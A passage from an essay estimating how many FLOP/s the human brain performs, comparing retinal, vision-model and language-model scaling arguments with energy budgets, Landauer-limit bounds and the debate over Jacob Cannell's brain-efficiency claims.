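| Electric fields | No effect on tasks | 0 | Field in 0.01 mm cubes every millisecond | 10^16 |
| Other axon signals | One variable per neuron, 10 updates per second | 10^13 | One variable per neuron, 1,000 updates per second | 10^15 |
| Chemistry inside neurons | Upkeep, or already covered by learning | 0 | Bhalla's 10^6 computations per second per neuron | 10^17 |

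## Estimates from brain functions that machines can perform

Functional estimates need no theory of which biological details matter, because they scale up from a machine that already does the job of one part of the brain:

whole-brain FLOP/s = machine's FLOP/s × (size of brain ÷ size of region) ÷ share of the region's job that the machine does

Suppose a program runs at 10^10 FLOP/s and does a tenth of the job of a region that makes up a hundredth of the brain. The estimate for the whole brain is then 10^10 × 100 ÷ 0.1 = 10^13 FLOP/s. The program's speed is easy to measure, but the other two numbers depend on judgement. The region's share of the brain could be measured by neurons, synapses, volume or energy use, and it is hard to say how much of a region's work a program does, because few regions have a single job.

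### Moravec's retina

The retina is the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its light-sensitive cells pass signals through several other kinds of neuron to about a million ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Neuroscientists understand this circuit unusually well, and some of its functions resemble the first steps of robot vision.

Hans Moravec explains his estimate in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (1998). Each ganglion cell reports differences in light across one patch of the image or from one moment to the next, which amounts to detecting edges and motion. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each such detection. Moravec assumed that the retina processes ten images per second, roughly the rate at which people stop seeing separate frames:

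10^6 optic nerve fibres × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second

He took the brain to be 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that in the 1980s he first scaled from the retina to the brain by the number of neurons and got 10^13. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina.

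In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg objected to scaling by volume because the retina and the brain differ too much in structure. He compared the 10^8 neurons in the retina with the 10^11 to 10^12 in the brain, a ratio of 1,000 to 10,000. Sandberg wrote that Moravec's estimate might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but his ratio gives 10^12 to 10^13, so he should have written "too large".

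Moravec replied that two small neurons use as much energy and material as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should maximise computation per unit of volume, however many cells that takes. Synapse counts give his argument some support. One estimate puts a billion synapses in the retina, or about ten per neuron, while the brain has over 2,000 per neuron. Scaling up from the retina by synapse count gives 10^14 to 10^15, at or above Moravec's figure.

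The retina's size affects the estimate as much as this dispute does. Moravec later gave its mass as 0.02 grams, but Rahul Sarpeshkar calculated 0.4 grams from its area and thickness. With Sarpeshkar's figure, the brain is only about 4,000 times as heavy as the retina, and Moravec's method gives 4 × 10^12, which lies between Sandberg's two figures.

### Networks that predict retinal cells

Moravec's list of the retina's functions was incomplete. The retina also anticipates where a moving object will be, signals when an expected flash fails to appear, adapts to changes in light and suppresses its output during rapid eye movements. More recent models are built to predict the signals that ganglion cells send to the brain, regardless of what functions those signals serve. According to the review *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025), deep neural networks are the most successful models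 of this kind, and predicting responses to moving natural scenes seems to require at least three layers.

Batty, Merel and colleagues (2017), in *Multilayer Recurrent Network Models of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses*, used recurrent networks, which feed their previous activity back in as input. Carlsmith reports that a two-layer version captured about 80% of the variation that a model could explain. Its input is a patch of 31 × 31 pixels, and each layer has 50 units:

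First layer: (961 pixels + 50 units) × 50 = 50,550 multiply-adds

Second layer: (50 units + 50 units) × 50 = 5,000 multiply-adds

The total is about 1.1 × 10^5 FLOPs every 0.83 milliseconds, or 1.3 × 10^8 FLOP/s. Carlsmith was unsure how to divide this among cells, so he assigned the whole network to one cell and rounded to 10^8. A million ganglion cells would then need 10^14 FLOP/s. The figure would be lower if neighbouring cells could share some calculations.

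Sharing makes an enormous difference to the other network that Carlsmith considered, which Niru Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained in 2019 on recordings from salamanders. Its predictions had a correlation above 0.7 with the cells' responses, when the cells' own reliability was about 0.8. The network needs 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to predict one cell, but most of that goes to its first layer, which processes the image. Predicting more cells only adds work in the last layer:

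| Cells predicted at once | FLOP/s for the network | FLOP/s per cell | FLOP/s for a million cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^16 |
| 10 | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^9 | 2 × 10^15 |
| 676 | 2.04 × 10^10 | 3 × 10^7 | 3 × 10^13 |
| 2,500 | 2.24 × 10^10 | 9 × 10^6 | 9 × 10^12 |

Carlsmith used the last row, rounded to 10^13 FLOP/s, but he did not feel he had a clear way to choose the number of cells. Scaling the three retinal estimates up to the brain gives these results:

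| Basis for scaling | Brain ÷ retina | Moravec | Maheswaranathan and colleagues | Batty and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |

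### Why the retinal estimates differ

For the same retina, the network estimates are 10,000 and 100,000 times higher than Moravec's. Moravec allowed 100 instructions per fibre ten times per second. Batty and colleagues' network gives a higher estimate because it does about 1,100 times as much arithmetic at each update and updates about 120 times as often.

Both increases come partly from a harder task. A network that predicts spikes to the nearest millisecond must update far more often than a program that looks for edges in ten images per second. Moravec wrote that 1,000 instructions per second was probably too little to simulate one neuron, and that his estimate assumed efficient programs imitating the combined function of a thousand neurons. His essay *Ripples and Puddles* repeats that representing each neuron explicitly would raise the requirement, perhaps by a lot. If the rest of the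 brain needs only the edges and motion, much of the networks' computation goes into reproducing details it doesn't need.

The functions missing from Moravec's list probably explain less of the difference. *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* cites work in which researchers analyzed a network model of the retina and explained its responses to reversed motion and missing flashes as combinations of simpler computations within the circuit. It would be surprising if adding a few such functions to edge and motion detection made the job 100,000 times harder.

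The networks also likely use more computation than they need. Maheswaranathan and colleagues' network needs about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s to process an image of 50 × 50 pixels, while the image classifier EfficientNet-B2 needs 10^10 FLOP/s to label ten much larger colour images per second. A typical classifier receives about 150,000 input values per image, 60 times as many as the retinal network, and probably does some of the retina's work when it identifies an object. Researchers have made little effort to find the smallest network that predicts retinal cells' responses well. When they looked for a smaller network for a single cortical neuron, a better design cut the computation by more than a hundredfold.

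On the other hand, the networks do not yet match a whole human retina. Researchers trained them on a few kinds of small black-and-white images, and the networks do not adapt to changing light. The retina may also be a poor guide to the brain, because it learns less and has much less feedback between its neurons. Carlsmith treats the network results as weak evidence that the brain needs more than 10^17 FLOP/s. Even that seems to give them too much weight, because the estimate depends heavily on the design of the network and on how many cells share it.

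### Image classifiers and the visual cortex

Carlsmith also tried a functional estimate for the visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2 sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, and the correct category is among its top five guesses about 95% of the time. A person who took the same kind of test scored 94.9%.

The comparison had some basis in similarities between classifiers and the visual cortex. Units in the early layers of these networks detect lines and edges at particular angles, as do neurons in V1, the first visual area of the cortex. In a 2019 study of monkeys, Santiago Cadena and colleagues used the internal activity of a trained classifier to predict how V1 neurons would respond to natural images. Their predictions accounted for about half of the explainable variation in the responses of the neurons they analysed.

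But the cortex is doing much more than naming objects. Cadena and colleagues recorded 307 neurons, and in only about half of them did the image account for more than 15% of the variation in firing. In those neurons it accounted for an average of 28%. Multiplying the three fractions gives a rough measure of how much V1 activity the classifier explains:

0.5 of neurons × 0.28 of their variation × 0.5 predicted by the network = 7%

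Other experiments have found that running and whisking affect V1 in mice, as does an animal's sense of where it is in a maze. Carlsmith guessed that classification uses between 1% of V1 and 10% of the whole visual cortex, with 1% of the visual cortex as a rough middle. He put V1 at 0.3 to 3% of the brain's neurons and the visual cortex at 1 to 10%.

Carlsmith then increased the classifier's 10^10 FLOP/s to allow for its failures. Classifiers of the time often did much worse on photographs unlike those they had trained on, and tiny changes to an image could make them misclassify it. People can also distinguish far more than 1,000 kinds of object. A factor of 10 would cover the difference between the classifier's input and the million fibres of the optic nerve. A factor of 100 matches the computation needed by a larger classifier that did better on unfamiliar photographs. He admits that he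 pulled the factor of 1,000 "out of thin air".

| Estimate | Share of the brain used for classification | Increase to reach human level | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 to 1% | 10 | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Middle | 0.01 to 0.1% | 100 | 10^15 to 10^16 |
| High | 0.003 to 0.03% | 1,000 | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

The shares may not mean much, however small they are. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. That question may have no right answer, not even one that sounds as cautious as "at least a millionth". He also notes that an object detector, which locates several things in one picture, needed 300 times as much computation per image as EfficientNet-B2. Starting from the detector instead could have raised the estimate by more than two orders of magnitude.

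### Drexler's comparisons

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) made the same kind of argument for several tasks, comparing the human brain with a machine that ran at 10^15 FLOP/s and cost about $150,000 in 2017. For each task, he estimated the fraction of the machine needed to perform it at human speed and the fraction of the brain's activity it would require.

| Task | Machine's FLOP/s | Assumed share of brain activity | Implied FLOP/s for the brain |
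|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying ten images per second | 10^10 | 0.1% | 10^13 |
| Transcribing speech | 10^9 | 0.1% | 10^12 |
| Translating one sentence per second | 10^11 | 1% | 10^13 |

All three results are at least 100 times lower than 10^15 FLOP/s. Drexler concluded that a machine with 10^15 FLOP/s probably equals or exceeds the brain's raw capacity. He argued that anyone who denies this would have to believe that a wide range of substantial mental tasks each use an implausibly small part of the brain.

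Drexler's estimate from image classification is 100 to 1,000 times lower than Carlsmith's middle estimate, although both start from 10^10 FLOP/s and 1% of the visual cortex. Carlsmith's allowance for the classifier's weaknesses accounts for a factor of 100. The rest comes from their different figures for the size of the visual cortex, which Drexler took to be 10% of the brain.

Using several tasks makes the estimate more reliable only if their errors are independent, and here they probably are not. In each case the machine did a narrow version of the task, and Drexler had to guess how much of the brain that version would use. The speech program turned sound into text without understanding it. Drexler described the translation program as comparable to a person's use of vocabulary, grammar and idiom, but not to broader understanding. If he consistently overestimated the share of the brain that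 these narrow versions would use, all three results are too low.

### What vision models do now

When Carlsmith and Drexler wrote, the best-known test of machine vision was to assign one label to a whole picture. Current models can also outline every object that matches a description, track those objects through a video, estimate distances and answer questions about a scene.

Meta's DINOv3, released in August 2025, learned from 1.7 billion images without human labels. With a little extra training on top, its output can support classification, outlining and depth estimation. The largest version has 6.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers (mostly weights) that a network learns in training. It divides a picture of 256 × 256 pixels into 256 patches and applies nearly all its parameters to each patch. Running it at ten images per second takes about:

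6.7 × 10^9 parameters × 2 FLOPs × 256 patches × 10 images per second = 3.4 × 10^13 FLOP/s

This is 3,400 times what EfficientNet-B2 needs, but the model also does more of the visual cortex's job. If it did a tenth of that job and the visual cortex were a tenth of the brain, the whole brain would need 3.4 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Meta also trained smaller versions to imitate the largest, including one with 300 million parameters that does nearly as well on many standard tests with about a twentieth of the computation. Using that version would lower the estimate to about 1.5 × 10^14 FLOP/s. The estimate would fall only because engineers compressed the model, since the brain is the same in both calculations.

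### The running cost of language models

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, cover much more of human thinking than image classifiers do. A language model writes one token (a short word or part of a longer one) at a time. Each token takes about one multiply-add, or two FLOPs, for every parameter the model uses.

Many models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. In this design, called a mixture of experts, a small network selects which groups of parameters to activate. Drexler compared this to the way different tasks activate different brain tissue, and cited a 2017 result that the design could increase a model's capacity 100 to 1,000 times with little extra computation.

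For a model with 40 billion active parameters, writing ten tokens per second takes:

4 × 10^10 parameters × 2 FLOPs × 10 tokens per second = 8 × 10^11 FLOP/s

That is about 10^12 FLOP/s at roughly three times the speed of ordinary speech. The developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, publish the numbers needed for this calculation. The table gives them for DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

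| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active parameters | FLOP/s at ten tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 7.4 × 10^11 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 6.4 × 10^11 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 1.0 × 10^11 |

These figures leave out the work of comparing each new token with earlier ones, which is small for short texts but grows with their length. They also leave out training, which takes far more computation. A single V100 could in principle do the arithmetic for any of the three models a hundred times over, but its memory is too small to hold them. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 would fill the memory of more than 20 V100s.

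Models of this size can do difficult intellectual work. DeepSeek-R1, a version of DeepSeek-V3 trained to reason at length, solved about 80% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a contest for strong American school students. DeepSeekMath-V2, released in November 2025 and built on the same design, solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Newer open-weight models are more capable.

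This is better evidence than the earlier comparisons in one respect. Nobody has to guess what share of the brain solves olympiad problems, because the working model itself shows that its computation is sufficient for the task. However, the speed of ten tokens per second is an assumption, and reasoning models write far more than they say in their final answers. Suppose DeepSeek-R1 writes 20,000 tokens on a problem that a person solves in one minute. To finish in the same time, it would need:

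20,000 tokens ÷ 60 seconds × 7.4 × 10^10 FLOPs per token = 2.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s

The hardest problems can take much more computation. DeepSeekMath-V2 got its olympiad result by generating many candidate proofs, checking them and revising the best. Contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem. If such a search used a billion tokens on one problem, it would need 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s to finish in that time. Estimates based on the same model can therefore be 10^12 or 10^16 FLOP/s, depending on how many tokens it needs to match a person.

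Language models also omit much of what a brain does. They do not control a body, and the figures above do not include vision. Adding the largest DINOv3 model at ten images per second would bring the total for DeepSeek-V3 to about 3.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s, nearly all of it for vision. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while it runs, so it can use what it has read in the current conversation but does not keep learning as a person does. Updating the parameters continuously would increase the arithmetic by only a small factor, but standard training methods need far more words than anyone hears in a lifetime.

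If the brain needs the same 7.4 × 10^11 FLOP/s as DeepSeek-V3 for the same abilities, then an estimate above 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain implies that these abilities use less than one part in 100,000 of its capacity. That seems too little for conversation, programming and mathematics. With the 2.5 × 10^13 FLOP/s of the reasoning example, the limit is one part in 4,000, which is more plausible. Carlsmith's wheelbarrow objection applies to both calculations, because a language model may do these things in a way that corresponds to no particular part of the brain.

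### Whether models work like the brain

The comparison would be stronger if models and brains solved tasks in similar ways. To test this, researchers show people and a model the same text or pictures. They then fit a simple formula that predicts brain activity from the model's internal activity, and test its predictions on new material.

For language, the similarity seems to cover only part of what the models can do. In 2025 Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues tested models of eight sizes at 34 stages of training. The models' similarity to the brain's language areas followed their knowledge of grammar more closely than their reasoning or knowledge of the world, which kept improving throughout training. Larger models were not reliably more similar once the comparison controlled for their greater number of internal features. The similarity is therefore weak evidence about the abilities that make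 language models useful, and it gives no reason to think that one model size is closer to the brain's computing capacity than another.

Some of the similarity may come from the method. Nima Hadidi and colleagues reported in 2025 that simple features, such as a word's position in a passage and the rate at which words appeared, could explain much of the apparent match in several widely used data sets.

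The results for vision are mixed. Abdulkadir Gokce and Martin Schrimpf compared more than 600 models and found that larger ones matched people's choices increasingly well, while their match to neural activity levelled off. Joséphine Raugel and colleagues tested versions of DINOv3 and found that larger models with more training resembled the brain more closely, especially if they were trained on the kinds of pictures people usually see.

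These studies support the idea that models and brains pick out some of the same features, which makes comparing them more reasonable. They do not measure how much computation either uses to find those features. Two DINOv3 models produce very similar results although one takes twenty times as much computation to run as the other, and a brain could represent the same information using a different amount of computation from either.

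## Energy use and thermodynamic limits

The human brain runs on about 20 watts. According to *The restless brain*, it uses 20% of the body's energy but makes up only 2% of its weight. Every spike and synaptic event uses energy, so the power supply limits how many can occur. It also limits how many bits the brain can erase, because the laws of physics set a minimum energy for erasing each one. Carlsmith uses this minimum to estimate a limit of about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, seven million times his central estimate.

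### Where the energy goes

Most of the energy that the brain uses for signalling goes to pumps that push sodium ions back out of cells. Sodium leaks into neurons even when they are at rest, and more enters with each spike and through the receptors at excitatory synapses. The pumps use one molecule of ATP for every three sodium ions they remove, so researchers can draw up an energy budget by estimating how many ions each process lets in.

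In 2001, David Attwell and Simon Laughlin drew up an energy budget for the grey matter of rodents and calculated that spikes took 47% of the signalling energy. They assumed that a spike lets in four times as much sodium as it needs, as it does in the giant axon of a squid. Some sodium is wasted because it flows in while potassium is already flowing out, so the two currents partly cancel. Later recordings showed that pyramidal neurons in the mammalian cortex let in only 24% more than the minimum. Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012) repeated the calculation with the new figure in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*. The share for spikes fell to 21%, and receptors on the receiving side of synapses became the largest item, at 50%.

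These budgets leave out upkeep, such as replacing proteins and moving materials along axons. Howarth and colleagues assume that upkeep takes 25% of the cortex's total energy, but cite estimates of up to 50% for the whole brain. *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain* cites an experiment in which about 45% of the brain's energy use continued after researchers blocked the sodium pumps. Lennie's (2003) budget for human cortex, in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, leaves a similar share for upkeep. The table splits his signalling figure into spikes and synapses, using his breakdown of the energy a spike requires.

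| Use of energy | Attwell and Laughlin, rodent, signalling only | Howarth and colleagues, rodent, signalling only | Howarth and colleagues, with upkeep | Lennie, human cortex, with upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resting potentials | 13% | 20% | 15% | 38% |
| Spikes | 47% | 21% | 16% | about 6% |
| Synapses | 40% | 59% | 44% | about 8% |
| Upkeep | – | – | 25% | about 48% |

Spikes and synapses account for much less of the energy in Lennie's budget, mainly because its neurons fire at 0.16 Hz, while the rodent budgets assume 4 Hz. In the cerebellum, resting potentials take 54% of the signalling energy because the tiny granule cells must maintain the voltage along very long axons.

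Estimates of the brain's energy budget are still changing. According to *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, a review from December 2025, older budgets overestimated the energy used by spikes but may have underestimated the energy used to recycle the sacs that hold neurotransmitter. These corrections matter little for an estimate of computation, because even if upkeep used 50% of the energy, that would only halve the amount available for computation.

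Energy use is also a poor guide to what a brain is doing at a given moment. *The restless brain* reports that performing a task often adds less than 5% to the brain's resting energy consumption, so a brain uses nearly the same power solving equations as it does daydreaming.

### Communication and computation

In 2021, William Levy and Victoria Calvert separated the energy the brain uses for computation from the energy it uses for communication. They started with the energy in the glucose that the brain burns, subtracted what cells lose as heat when they turn glucose into ATP, and then divided the cortex's energy use by purpose. They defined computation as the process by which a neuron combines its synaptic inputs on the way to firing. Communication includes sending spikes along axons and releasing neurotransmitter.

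Levy and Calvert estimated that computation in the human cortex uses only 0.1 watts, while communication uses 3.5 watts, 35 times as much. The ratio depends heavily on how computation is defined and on how much energy each process is assumed to use. If all the current through receptors counted as computation, then in the rodent energy budget of Howarth and colleagues, computation would use 50% of the signalling energy, while spikes and neurotransmitter release together would use only about 30%. Levy and Calvert's result is therefore better evidence that the brain uses a lot of energy to move information than that computation uses exactly 1/36 of the combined energy.

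### The least energy needed to erase a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, connected information with heat. Suppose a memory cell holds either 0 or 1, and a computer resets it to 0 without checking which it held. Two possible states of the cell have become one. Its entropy, which depends on the logarithm of the number of possible states, has fallen by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. Adding heat Q to surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T, so the heat must be at least:

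Q = kT ln 2

This is the Landauer limit. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues tested it with a microscopic particle that could sit in either of two wells, and their results agreed with the principle. The relevant temperature for the brain is that of the blood and skull, which carry its heat away, or about 310 kelvin:

1.38 × 10^-23 J/K × 310 K × 0.693 = 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit

20 watts ÷ (3 × 10^-21 joules per bit) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second

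Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, uses the same power and principle but calculates a maximum of 1.6 × 10^22 operations per second. He gives the Landauer limit at body temperature as 1.3 × 10^-21 joules, less than half the correct value, probably because he used the base-ten logarithm of 2 (0.301) instead of the natural logarithm (0.693). Using the base-ten logarithm reproduces both his figures. The error makes his maximum 2.3 times too high, which matters little on this scale.

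A limit of 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second assumes that the brain spends all its energy on erasing bits, with perfect efficiency. If only Levy and Calvert's 0.1 watts counted, the limit for the cortex would be about 3 × 10^19. The brain may erase far fewer bits than that. Sandberg cites a 2010 study in which Michael Monteforte and Fred Wolf found that a network of simple model neurons loses about one bit per spike. At one spike per second in each of 10^11 neurons, the brain would lose about 10^11 bits per second, for which the thermodynamic minimum is less than a billionth of a watt.

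### From erased bits to FLOP/s

A limit on erased bits becomes a limit on FLOP/s only if each FLOP erases bits. On ordinary computers it does. Adding 58 and 23 gives 81, but nobody can recover the two original numbers from 81 alone. An operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and keeps only one 8-bit result erases at least eight bits. Real circuits erase many more along the way:

| What one 8-bit operation erases | Bits erased | Most operations per second on 20 watts |
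|---|---|---|
| Only the surplus input | 8 | 9 × 10^20 |
| Every bit lost in the most efficient current design for a digital multiplier | 512 | 1.4 × 10^19 |
| One bit for each of the 3,000 transistors in a typical multiplier | 3,000 | 2 × 10^18 |

These figures describe an ideal computer that has the brain's power supply and does standard arithmetic, but the brain may do something else. Carlsmith again uses the analogy of replacing a bridge. The amount of mortar in the original limits how many bricks the replacement needs only if the original was made of bricks, not steel.

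A computation can also avoid erasing bits. If a computer adds 58 and 23 and keeps the 23 along with the sum, 81, it can recover the 58, so the addition erases nothing. Such an operation is called logically reversible, and in principle any computation can be done this way. The computer saves its intermediate results, copies the final answer, and then runs the program backwards to clear everything else. The extra time and memory are fairly modest for large computations.

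The amount of information lost in solving a problem is a poor measure of how hard the problem is. Factoring the product of two primes erases nothing in principle, because only one pair of primes gives each product, but a computer still needs an enormous number of FLOPs to factor a large one. If the brain used reversible steps, matching it could take more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s without any violation of physics.

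### Why Carlsmith still treats the figure as a bound

The limit on erased bits implies a limit on FLOP/s if the smallest useful operation in the brain erases at least one bit on average, and if one FLOP is enough to reproduce what matters about that operation. The physicists Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel both seemed to expect something like this when Carlsmith consulted them. Kaplan argued that computers rarely do much with a bit before erasing it. Riedel gave the example of a rock flying at someone's head. Trillions of photons reach the eye, and the brain has to reduce them to a decision to dodge left or right, which means discarding nearly all of the information.

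Riedel's example shows that the brain probably erases many bits, but not how much computation it does before erasing them. Carlsmith does not find these arguments decisive. Paul Christiano pointed out that brains might have relied on reversible mechanisms from the start if evolution had access to useful ones.

Carlsmith is more persuaded by the fact that the brain's parts look nothing like reversible hardware. A reversible algorithm saves energy only on a machine that wastes almost none, and engineers are a long way from building one. The V100 graphics processor uses about a billion times the Landauer limit for each FLOP. Neurons also waste energy because they are large and warm, rely on molecules drifting at random across synapses, and boost their signals to overcome noise. Carlsmith calculates that a single spike uses 10^10 to 10^11 times kT. Wolpert, who studies the thermodynamics of computation,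 notes in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) that all this machinery serves to send a single bit down an axon. He expects the Landauer calculation to overestimate the brain's computation substantially, and thinks that anyone who believes the brain needs much more than 10^22 FLOP/s has to address that calculation.

Christiano reached a lower figure by counting ATP molecules. Each one releases about 25 kT, or 10^-19 joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can use at most 2 × 10^20 per second. He was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful computation as one FLOP, which gives an upper limit of 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

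Some of the brain's computation may use far less energy than its spikes do. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, thought it possible that some processes in the brain are close to reversible and contribute to its computation. By one estimate, the machinery that assembles proteins uses only about ten times the Landauer limit. But it would be surprising if evolution had produced a brain that computes very efficiently in undetected processes while using billions of times more energy on every spike.

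Carlsmith concludes that the brain is very unlikely to need more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, and that even 10^20 or 10^21 is probably more than enough. He acknowledges that the persuasive part of the argument is about wasteful hardware and hardly uses Landauer's principle. Without the principle, there is no special reason to allow one FLOP per kT ln 2 of energy rather than one per ATP molecule or one per thousand ATP molecules.

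The bound does not apply to every way of simulating a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom's highest figure, 10^43 FLOP/s, is far above the bound but does not contradict it, because simulating a process can take far more computation than the process performs. Beniaguev and colleagues trained a deep network to imitate one neuron, and simulating a whole brain this way would need 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s. If each FLOP erased eight bits, this would erase 1.6 × 10^22 bits per second, more than the brain's 20 watts allows, so the brain cannot be doing that arithmetic in the ordinary irreversible way.

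### What a synaptic event costs

Measurements of neurons' energy use give a more useful limit. In 1998 Simon Laughlin and colleagues used recordings from the blowfly's retina to compare the information that cells transmit with the ATP they use. They found that cells and synapses use 10^5 to 10^8 times the thermodynamic minimum energy per bit, which they took to be kT. Levy and Calvert also found that a neuron computes about 10^8 times less efficiently than physics allows.

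Lennie's figures give a cost for synaptic events directly. Each spike uses 2.4 × 10^9 molecules of ATP and reaches 17,500 synapses:

2.4 × 10^9 ATP ÷ 17,500 synapses ≈ 1.4 × 10^5 ATP, or 1.4 × 10^-14 joules per event

This includes a share of the energy used to send the spike along the axon. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) offers a rough check by dividing the total energy use of primate cortex by the number of synapses, which gives 1.6 to 2.8 × 10^5 ATP per synapse per second. At an average of 0.5 events per second, that is two to four times Lennie's estimate of the energy used per event. A higher figure makes sense because the total also includes energy for upkeep and resting potentials.

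Dividing 20 watts by the cost of an event gives the most events that the brain could afford if it spent energy on nothing else:

| Assumed cost of one synaptic event | Joules | Most events per second on 20 watts |
|---|---|---|
| 10^5 kT (Laughlin, low) | 4 × 10^-16 | 5 × 10^16 |
| 1.4 × 10^5 ATP (Lennie) | 1.4 × 10^-14 | 1.4 × 10^15 |
| 10^8 kT (Laughlin, high) | 4 × 10^-13 | 5 × 10^13 |

Lennie's energy figure is the best of the three because it applies to synapses in the human cortex, whereas Laughlin's figures are for transmitting a bit in a fly. The resulting limit of 1.4 × 10^15 is close to the top of the range based on synapse counts and firing rates. The two estimates are only partly independent, because Lennie's energy budget is also evidence for the low firing rates in that range.

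At 100 FLOPs per event, 1.4 × 10^15 events per second would need 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s, close to the top of Carlsmith's mechanistic range. The brain does not have the energy for many more events, so a much higher estimate has to assume more computation per event or computation between events. The Landauer limit would allow much more computation, since the energy used by one synaptic event could in theory erase nearly five million bits.

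### The dispute over the brain's efficiency

Jacob Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is much closer to the physical limits than these comparisons suggest, probably within roughly a factor of ten for a machine of its size. If he is right, engineers will have little room to improve ordinary hardware once it matches the brain. His argument is based mostly on the energy needed to send signals through wires.

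Cannell treats a wire as a row of tiles about one nanometre long, roughly the size of an electron's wavelength. In his model, a bit moves along the wire by being copied from tile to tile, and each copy uses up the minimum energy for a reliable bit. He puts this at up to one electronvolt (1.6 × 10^-19 joules), about 50 times the Landauer limit at room temperature, because a bit with less energy would flip too often. This comes to roughly 100 femtojoules (10^-13 joules) per bit per millimetre, or 10 if the computer tolerates and corrects more errors. Actual wires on chips use about this much. The brain has around 10^9 metres of axons and dendrites, so sending ten bits per second through all of it would take:

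10 bits per second × 10^12 millimetres × 10^-13 joules = 1 watt

Levy and Calvert's 3.5 watts for communication is within a factor of four of this figure. Cannell makes a similar argument for synapses, comparing each synaptic event to an analog multiplication with 8-bit precision. Such a multiplication takes about 100,000 charged particles at 0.1 electronvolts each, so 10^14 events per second would need at least 0.16 watts.

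*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by a writer using the name DaemonicSigil, disputes each step of Cannell's argument. Moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. Holding a bit reliably in place takes a lot of energy, but a machine can in principle recover nearly all of it afterwards and lose only kT ln 2. Physics also doesn't require multiplication to use continuous quantities. A digital multiplication could use less than 0.32 electronvolts, whereas Cannell's method needs thousands.

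The physicist Steven Byrnes, who also wrote *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, criticized the tile model. When the voltage rises at one end of a short wire on a chip, it rises along the whole wire almost at once. The parts of the wire never hold different bits, so nothing erases one bit to make room for another. The commenter spxtr gave a counterexample, a 100-metre coaxial cable. With one watt of signal power, it could carry about 160 billion bits per second while losing 0.9 watts as heat. This loss is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, less than a hundredth of Cannell's lower figure.

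Cannell replied that he had meant conventional, irreversible computers, and agreed he should say so more consistently. He thinks alternatives such as superconducting wires are impractical for the foreseeable future. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, the organiser of a 2023 prize for checking Cannell's argument had previously given a talk on his views. After the debate, the organiser became much more sceptical and thought the tile model was probably invalid.

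The critics have the stronger argument about physics, because the coaxial cable is an ordinary wire and beats the limit Cannell derived for ordinary wires. His comparison with existing chips may still be right as a point about engineering, since a brain cannot use thick cables or superconductors. But neither side's figures lead to a new estimate of FLOP/s, because calculating the brain's operations per joule requires already knowing how many operations it performs.

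### Brain watts and chip efficiency

One shortcut around this problem is to assume that the brain is as efficient as a computer and multiply its 20 watts by a chip's FLOP per joule. The table gives the results for several machines. The newest is Nvidia's Rubin, a 2026 graphics processor that draws roughly 2,000 watts and performs about 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, or up to 5 × 10^16 with 4-bit numbers.

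| Machine | FLOP per joule | "Brain" FLOP/s at 20 watts | Power needed for 10^15 FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average computer in the mid-2010s (operations, not FLOPs) | 4 × 10^7 | 8 × 10^8 | 25 megawatts |
| Titan X graphics processor, 2015 | 2.5 × 10^10 | 5 × 10^11 | 40 kilowatts |
| V100, 16-bit | 3 × 10^11 | 7 × 10^12 | 3 kilowatts |
| Frontier supercomputer, 64-bit | 8 × 10^10 | 1.6 × 10^12 | 12 kilowatts |
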